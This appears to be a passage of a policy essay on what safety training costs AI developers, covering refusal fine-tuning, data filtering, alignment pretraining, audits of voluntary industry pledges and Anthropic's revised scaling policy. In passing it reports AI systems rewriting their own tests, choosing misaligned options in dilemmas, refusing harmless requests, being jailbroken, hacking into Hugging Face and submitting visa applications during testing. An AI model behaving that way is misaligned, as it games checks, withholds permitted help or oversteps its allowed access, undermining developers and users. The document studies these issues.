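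Hints like these can speed up learning, which saves money. But they can't stop a model from rewriting its tests if that was already the highest-scoring strategy. A safety penalty has to change which strategy scores highest, so the model must have no way to recover the lost reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of hint is sure to preserve the best policy in every environment.

### Safety fine-tuning

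OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported an alignment tax. Training on human feedback made the model score lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary pretraining back into the process reduced these declines without making raters like the answers less, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), later researchers found similar declines and had the most success with model merging, which combines the model's weights from before and after safety training, though a slight decline remained.

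The losses can be much larger in models that reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Learning to reason had raised its average score on three math and science tests from 41% to 63%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions the model answered harmfully from 17% to 60%. The team fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. When the refusals were short and formulaic, the model gave almost no harmful answers, but its average test score fell to 32%, below the 41% it had scored before learning to reason. When each refusal followed a long chain of thought, the model kept most of its ability but still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

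The fine-tuning took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so the averages are rough. The two other reasoning models in the study also lost accuracy. One lost 8 points on a science test after training on the longer refusals and became no safer. The other, a close relative of the model that wrote those refusals, lost 1 point. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

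*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that guess by having the model put the safety examples into its own words before training on them. For a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, this recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to training on short refusals. It recovered only about 3 points with a dataset that had done less damage. With the short-refusal data, the rewriting also lowered the share of safe replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, from 99% to 91%. The team found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model already recognised harmful requests.

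Ordinary fine-tuning may change far more of the model than it needs to. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference between a safe and an unsafe reply is concentrated in roughly the first ten tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy every token of an example. In the paper's method, the model writes its own reply, and training compares each token with what a frozen copy of the model would have favoured if told to be safe, changing almost nothing where the two agree.

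*SAVeR²* tackles the conflict inside each training step. Let $g_s$ be the direction in which the safety data would move the weights, as a gradient, and $g_r$ the direction for a set of reasoning problems. If the two conflict, so that $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle<0$, the method removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

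To a first approximation, the safety step then does not harm reasoning. This holds for small steps, and only for the kinds of problem that the developer included in the mix.

The table gives the main results. Each group of researchers used its own tests, so the scores are comparable within a row but not between groups.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Capability score | Harmful answers |
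|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | Token-by-token comparison | 51.7 → 48.0 | 65.9% → 15.4% |
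| Fu and colleagues | 8 billion | Token-by-token comparison | 84.0 → 86.6 | 27.3% → 1.9% |
| *SAVeR²* | 7 billion | Several rewards, conflicts removed | 65.5 → 64.8 | 46.8% → 1.6% |
| *SAVeR²* | 14 billion | Several rewards, conflicts removed | 73.4 → 73.8 | 44.0% → 0% |

The loss in capability clearly depends more on the method of safety training than on the decision to do it. A developer that tried training on short refusals in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that safety training ruins reasoning models, while one using a better method a year later would have seen almost no loss. *SAVeR²* also reports training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is the best evidence that safety training can cause only a small loss in a very large model, though it comes from a single capability test.

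In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose to 86.6 entirely because of gains on two coding tests. Its mathematics scores fell by less than a point and its score on a graduate-level science test fell by about two. The higher average is consistent with the rule that a cap can't improve the best policy, because real training never finds the best policy, and extra training of almost any kind may turn up a better one than the model already had.

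Some of the tax has also shifted to refusals of harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. *SAVeR²* raised these refusals from 4.7% to 22.3%, and to 47.7% before the team added training to prevent them. The test requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but people who work in medicine or security might see many. In Fu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 6.2%.

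The protection is also weaker than the last column of the table suggests. When Fu and colleagues tried a large set of human-written jailbreaks, at least one worked for 62% of the harmful requests they tested on that model. Making the model robust against a persistent attacker might reduce its capability further, and their results don't show by how much.

### Rewarding how the model got there

*SAVeR²* comes fairly close to a clean test of reward shaping, which would train one model twice on the same data, once with a reward for the outcome alone and once with an extra term for conduct. It compares its four separate rewards with standard reinforcement learning, in which the whole response gets a single verdict of safe or unsafe. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training with the single verdict raised the average safety score from 44 to 79 and lowered capability from 65.5 to 61.8. Training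 with the four rewards instead raised safety to 93 and lowered capability to 64.8.

That comparison overstates the effect of the rewards, because the full method also includes a warm-up stage, chosen prompts and the removal of conflicting steps. Removing one reward at a time is more informative. Without the reward for assessing the request during reasoning, a score for safe reasoning fell from 78 to 52, while a mathematics score fell by less than one point and a coding score rose by about one. Rewarding better conduct in addition to safe answers therefore reduced ability little or not at all, at least in this set-up. However, this reward grades the chain of thought itself, so a lab that keeps its models' reasoning out of the reward would have to give up one constraint to use the other.

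Process-based rewards, which judge each step of a solution, can also make a model more capable. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one grader to check every step of a mathematical solution and another to check only whether the final answer was right. When each grader chose among many candidate solutions, the step-by-step grader picked a correct one for 78% of the problems and the final-answer grader for 72%. But the step-by-step grader needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, whereas a program can check final answers with almost no human work. A benchmark score would not measure this extra labour. The experiment used the graders to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it is only indirect evidence about training rewards.

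### Leaving hazardous text out

Data filtering carries a different risk from fine-tuning, because a mistake in the pretraining data may go unnoticed until the most expensive part of training is over. A bad fine-tuning recipe can damage skills the model already has, but the developer can go back to the earlier version and try again.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same design. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. They saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology. One full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no instruction training, so filtering could still cause a subtler loss in a polished product.

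The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. This resistance makes filtering attractive for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on 300 million tokens doesn't take much computation, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They suspect that good text is harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Even the comparatively harmless datasets and tests used in this research cost over $200,000 to make.

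*DETER* (2026) gives a reason to be more cautious. Its experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding active suppression, which trains the model away from medical text during pretraining, raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Predicting medical prose is easier than answering hard questions about pathogens, and the models were smaller, so the results may not conflict. But if models can relearn dangerous skills from that little data, a developer would get much less protection for the same tax.

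Filtering can also weaken a model in subjects close to the one the developer wants to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical text lost a little ability in biology but had no measurable loss in other sciences or the humanities. For the same loss of medical ability, removing single tokens preserved more ability in biology than removing whole documents. For the largest model, token filtering also made learning medicine 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

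The two versions differed again when the researchers taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model with token filtering learned this well, but the one with document filtering refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that tested its model straight after pretraining would not have discovered this problem until post-training.

All these experiments aim to lower scores on tests of unwanted knowledge. Lower scores are not a commercial loss when nobody would pay for that knowledge. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, warn that limiting some capabilities can hinder commercial aims. Their example is coding, which is valuable to customers but also useful for cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how well filtering can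 limit offensive hacking skills while keeping the closely related skills of defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

A developer that runs its own models can limit what it loses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative to filtering that confines hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public model and keep the complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database when it serves vetted users, since it can still use information it reads in a prompt. Neither option helps a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't choose who downloads them.

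### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add text to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of invented dilemmas, each with one aligned option and one misaligned option, such as making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals instead of its developers' goals. The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text showed AI systems behaving well in similar situations, the rate fell to 9%. On dilemmas for which the team had written no such text, it fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate on the first set of dilemmas from 45% to only 31%.

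The advantage remained after both models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The models were choosing between two written options and were too weak to be tested acting on their own, so the benefit in a real product is uncertain.

Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the extra text ran throughout training, and to 47% when it came only near the end. The paper calls this a minimal tax. MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 53% to 47% in both of the late versions, though the paper describes it as largely steady. In the version with extra text throughout, scores on two easy reasoning tests fell by 11 points each. Each full run took about 20,000 chip-hours, so the team ran each version only once, and nobody knows how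 much of these drops is due to chance.

The late version takes little compute to try. It adds a billion tokens of training after the first 550 billion, or about 40 chip-hours if compute per token stays the same. A lab could run it several times on its own model to measure any loss in performance before committing to it.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these models are much smaller than the ones labs sell, and size affects different constraints differently. Anthropic's early work on human feedback found a loss of performance in small models that disappeared in larger ones, and Fu and colleagues' smallest model lost the most. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety behaviour in three model families improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, so experiments below that size may exaggerate the difficulty. But size alone doesn't prevent the loss, since Huang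 and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost half its score. Filtering became more effective in larger models in the token-level experiments, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the concern that larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents a filter misses.

A bigger omission is that none of these experiments estimates how much revenue a developer loses for each point its model drops on a test. People who use a chatbot to draft letters might not notice a two-point drop, but it might decide which coding agent a company chooses. Refusals could matter more than lower scores, because customers notice them at once.

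The papers also leave out delay and staff time. They report chip-hours at most, and nearly every method here uses few of them. They don't count the months researchers spent finding a method that worked, or the time a lab would need to repeat its safety tests after changing the data. In a close race, a delay like the nine months Leike guessed for InstructGPT could hurt a developer far more than a two-point drop. Published methods save the next developer some of this time, but fitting a method to a new model still takes people away from other work.

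These results could also be biased in either direction. Academic teams start from someone else's finished model and add safety at the end, while a lab can adjust all its training together and might get a lower tax. But researchers who introduce a method have every reason to show it at its best, and it may do worse on tests they didn't choose.

### Which constraints are cheap enough

Large labs probably don't need an agreement to do basic safety fine-tuning. Harmful answers bring them scandals and lawsuits, which gives them a fairly high $\lambda$ of their own, and the better methods now lower reasoning ability by only a point or two, if at all. Competition may still make the training less strict. A lab that loses customers over refusals can loosen the rules a little, and its model will then answer some requests it should have refused.

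People who fine-tune open-weight models are in a worse position. They often work with small models, where the tax is highest, and the simplest recipe does the most damage. Fu and colleagues' method needs no outside examples and ran on two to four chips, so the makers of fine-tuning software could include something like it. But a hobbyist with no customers or reputation at stake has a $\lambda$ close to zero, so even a one-point loss is a reason to skip it. This group will adopt a safe method only if the tax is zero or the method is less trouble than the alternative.

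Filtering out text on biological weapons appears practical for most developers that pretrain general-purpose models. It takes little computation, the experiments found no general loss of capability, and few customers want the missing knowledge. Consistent with this, several large labs say they already filter some of this material. The exception is a company that sells to drug makers or virologists, because filtering would remove knowledge those customers want. If the company keeps its weights private, it can offer them a separate model or a database. If it publishes its weights, it has to choose between filtering the text and meeting those customers' needs.

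Alignment pretraining falls in between. A lab racing closely with its rivals might accept a two-point drop in exchange for better-behaved agents, which its customers also want, but it would probably reject a six-point loss in general knowledge. Larger and repeated runs could show whether that loss is real, and a lab can do them alone.

The case for coordination is strongest for hazardous skills that customers pay for, above all in cybersecurity. A lab that weakened its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws could lose programmers and security firms to a rival that didn't. Better training methods may not help much, because the harm and the revenue come from nearly the same skill. Each lab would have good reason to wait until the others promised to do the same, and the experiments so far provide no estimate of what keeping its own promise would cost.

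## What audits of company pledges found

Since 2023, AI developers have made several joint safety pledges, usually at a government's invitation. A joint pledge could in principle reassure a developer that would accept a costly training constraint only if its rivals did too. For that to work, the pledge has to cover training, and outsiders have to be able to check whether developers kept it.

### What the companies promised

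In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The companies also promised to mark AI-made images and sound, report publicly on new models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

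The word "training" appears once in the document, in a promise to support "the education and training of students and workers". A company could keep all eight commitments without changing its training data, rewards or fine-tuning.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, they promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks.

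The strongest limit on training in any of these pledges is a promise not to develop a model. But each company picks the threshold at which its promise applies, and one that wants to keep training can set it high. The measures for staying below the threshold include "modifying system behaviours", which could mean safety fine-tuning or only a filter on the finished model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a similar set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The commitments mainly cover safety teams, red-teaming, data security, secure infrastructure, transparency and research on advanced risks. Most of these also appear in the American pledge, and none in itself limits how a company trains a model.

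The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Its terms fit on one page and consist of four layers of checks:

- Each company sets up internal controls. In the words that the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes, these "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
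- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The first layer mentions training only as something to monitor. If a lab noticed during training that its model was becoming good at hacking, it could finish training and add a filter afterwards. The accord does not specify any data to leave out or behaviour to penalise.

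Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials also announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues, commitments worked when someone could punish the players who broke them. Companies that break this agreement risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

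### How companies scored on the 2023 pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough check on any of these pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

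The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
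| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest of these averages is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result in the study. The lowest average has two values because Palantir, a data-analysis firm, scores zero for guarding model weights in the paper's text but full marks in its chart.

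Companies tended to keep the pledges that also helped their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only five published safety evaluations that met the standard. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Google and Inflection were the only companies to show that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. This pattern fits the incentives in the formal models, although a company might have done some of the unmet items without publicizing it.

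Vague wording made the scoring harder. The companies had promised to protect children, for instance, without defining what would count. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps, so some of the passes are generous.

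None of the 30 items covers how a company trains its models. A company can satisfy the closest item, on advancing safety research, by publishing papers about methods it never uses in its own products. The study is therefore good evidence of how companies treat voluntary promises in general, but it offers almost no evidence about whether they adopt training constraints.

### Audits of the Seoul frameworks

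The Seoul signatories promised to write down how they would manage severe risks, so auditors can at least read the documents. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

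One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear capability threshold at which the company would pause development. This threshold is the part of the Seoul pledge that could restrain training, and without one a company can say it has kept its pledge no matter what it trains.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+, and most of the eight companies got a grade in the D range. The reviewers grade companies against their own view of good practice, which includes things that no company promised, so a D doesn't mean that a company broke a pledge. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which yields some unpublished information, but the companies report it themselves.

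### What a public document can prove

A zero in Wang and colleagues' study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the share of companies that really carry out some measure, $d$ the share of those that publish enough to prove it, and $f$ the share of the remaining companies that earn the point anyway, with a statement they don't live up to. The average score is then

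$$\text{score} = c\,d + (1-c)\,f$$

An auditor who works from public documents sees only the left-hand side. The score for guarding model weights was 17%. Assuming that no company got a point it didn't deserve, $f$ is zero. Then 17% of companies guard their weights if all of those that do explain how. If only a third of those that do explain how, the true figure is 51%. Secrecy is quite plausible here, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But three companies each earned two of the three points on this commitment, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

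An audit can also wrongly withhold credit. Wang and colleagues tried to keep $f$ low by asking for specific evidence. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave it no point either, because they required it to share something that was not already public.

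Even a real, well-documented process can fail when a company is in a hurry. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming in 2024. In September 2026, as Duball recounts, *The New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had disregarded its staff's security concerns months before its model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The 2024 score may have been right at the time, but it could not show how OpenAI would behave under a tight deadline two years later.

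Public documents are even weaker evidence about training constraints. To confirm that a company had filtered its training data or kept the chain of thought out of the reward, an outsider would need the data, the reward code, and some assurance that the company actually used both in training.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", with four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up against deception. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments of AI companies don't yet draw extensively on non-public information, whereas auditors in more established industries routinely do.

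Sometimes the public can't see the standard either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the US government was withholding its rules for the most advanced models. Outside researchers could not build anything like Wang and colleagues' 30 items from rules they aren't allowed to read.

### Whether pledges changed anything

Even if an auditor with full access found that a company had kept its promise in full, the company might have done the same without signing. Companies help draft these pledges and can decline to sign them, so they are free to promise what they already do.

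In Wang and colleagues' audit, the seven companies that signed the pledges in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Committing early or belonging to an industry group may make companies behave better.

These are nearly the same comparison, however. The forum's six members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and all six were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was a start-up outside the forum and scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed later. So there is no sign in the data that signing early helps by itself, though one company is too little evidence to be sure. Forum membership also raised scores directly, since it was the main way to earn one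 of the 30 points.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. The two groups signed only about two months apart and both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so extra time is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

A fairer test would score companies before and after the pledge and include some that never signed. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the signatories' average scores before and after, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ those of similar non-signatories, the estimated effect of the pledge is

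$$(P_1-P_0)-(N_1-N_0)$$

If signatories rose from 40% to 55% while the others rose from 30% to 40%, the pledge's estimated effect would be 5 points, not 15. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge, which is doubtful when companies choose whether to sign.

None of the audits described here compares companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't, and for the 2023 pledge that would be hard to do now. Most of the leading American developers signed it, and two companies that had not, xAI and the French company Mistral, signed the Seoul commitments ten months after the first American ones. The comparison would be easier for the 2026 accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories, so a researcher who scored all eight companies now and again in a year would have a small comparison group.

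There is already some reason to expect a modest effect. The day after the signing, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already put several of the accord's practices in place, including internal guardrails against dangerous uses. If so, those parts of the accord required nothing new of them. Such a pledge can still be useful because it makes dropping a practice later more awkward, but it does not show that companies will accept new costly constraints.

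### What the 2026 signatories have done since

In early October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force's first action was a response to an Anthropic model. A State Department spokesman said the model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

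By the middle of the month, the task force had adopted a charter and was telling labs to report such incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no penalty to impose.

The pledge the companies signed in September had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accepted some when they met the task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is weaker, because each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance,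 according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

As of early December, the accord had set deadlines, but none had passed. The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when the companies accepted open-ended duties that nobody was responsible for monitoring. Rivals can easily check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January if the company names the auditor.

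The auditor's next steps are much less certain. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit. They write their own internal standards, choose the firm that checks them and send the results to a committee of their own board. None of the four layers requires them to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. The accord has made some progress on precision but little on public verification.

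A signatory may therefore learn in January that the other five have hired auditors without learning whether any of them has changed how it trains its models.

### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary pledges often defend them as a first draft of regulation. The companies that made commitments in 2023 said they intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The 2026 accord, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), also allows for later regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start.

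A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as companies promised to do at Seoul, and the European Union's code of practice has similar provisions. Companies can also help turn state rules into national ones, and a company that already bears the cost of a safety measure has good reason to want a law that requires competitors to adopt it. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's plan, published in June, for a federal law that would incorporate recent and pending state laws.

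A pledge may instead reduce the pressure to pass a law. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's answer to a series of alarming safety failures, and contrasts Amodei's caution with the attitude of White House adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

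At the federal level, the American record so far fits the second reading somewhat better. President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed some requirements, lasted less than two years, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 formally remained in place. Three years after those commitments, the government responded to a series of hacking incidents with another voluntary agreement. But this doesn't show that the pledges prevented a law, because Congress might have been just as deadlocked without them. Wang and colleagues also note that there is little evidence yet on how well either voluntary or mandatory AI policies work.

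A law modelled on these pledges would require companies to test their models, secure them, report on them and hire auditors. Those duties could make a training constraint easier to verify if the auditors had access to training records, but a developer could meet them all without changing how it trains its models.

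## From one company's pause promise to calls for joint restraint

The joint pledges barely affected training, but in September 2023 Anthropic alone made a much stronger promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It was the first AI company to publish such a framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, count eleven companies that have since adopted something similar.

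Anthropic's policy described levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. The company called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This is an extreme training constraint, because a developer that keeps such a promise may have to give up a whole model, not just a few points on a test.

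The promise had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global disaster. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would also press the US government to regulate. The promise already depended on rivals' behavior long before most people noticed.

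Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to do difficult safety work on time, including protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. These are mainly filters, access controls and security for the model weights. A company's self-imposed deadline can evidently produce expensive safeguards, but nobody found out whether this one would have stopped a training run.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

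On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which attributes the change to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

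The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate AI research, it thinks the industry should provide a strong argument that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic itself will log all critical development work, search the logs for training data or processes that depart from Claude's constitution, and test how its models behave. It makes no unilateral promise to hold a model back until it can provide that argument.

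Williams and Freund report a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive is weaker now, but people can still disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

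Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was, and some now trust its other commitments less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others dispute the word "implied". The critics seem right about 2023, when the exception applied only in an emergency. By late 2024, a careful reader of the footnote could have seen that Anthropic might continue if its rivals did.

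Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk it was adding. They preferred an open withdrawal, especially because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports. They still worried that other companies would copy the withdrawal without publishing such reports, and they doubted that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would alarm people as much as a pause would.

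The threat of embarrassment did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The withdrawal also seems to have done little commercial damage, since nine months later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's argument depends on how likely a pause is to hand the lead to a more dangerous developer. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley uses illustrative figures to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet if the chance of disaster is 20% when Anthropic moves quickly and 40% when any other lab does.

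That depends on how long the lab stops. Let $r$ be the chance of disaster if the careful lab presses on and leads, $r'$ the lower chance if it pauses and still leads, and $R$ the chance if a rival leads. If the pause loses the lead with probability $q$, it makes the world safer when

$$(1-q)\,r' + q\,R < r, \quad\text{so}\quad q < \frac{r-r'}{R-r'}$$

On Dearnaley's figures of 20% risk for the careful lab and 40% for its rival, a pause that cut the careful lab's risk to 15% would be worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead were below 20%. If the rival's risk were only 25%, the pause would be worthwhile up to a 50% chance of losing the lead. By this test, a lab three months ahead could probably justify a delay of a few weeks, but not a pause with no end date. Anthropic therefore had a decent case against promising to stop for as long as safety required, but a much weaker one against short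 delays.

$R$ is the least reliable number, because a lab has to judge its own competitors to estimate it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, but the inequality would favor continuing for every one of them.

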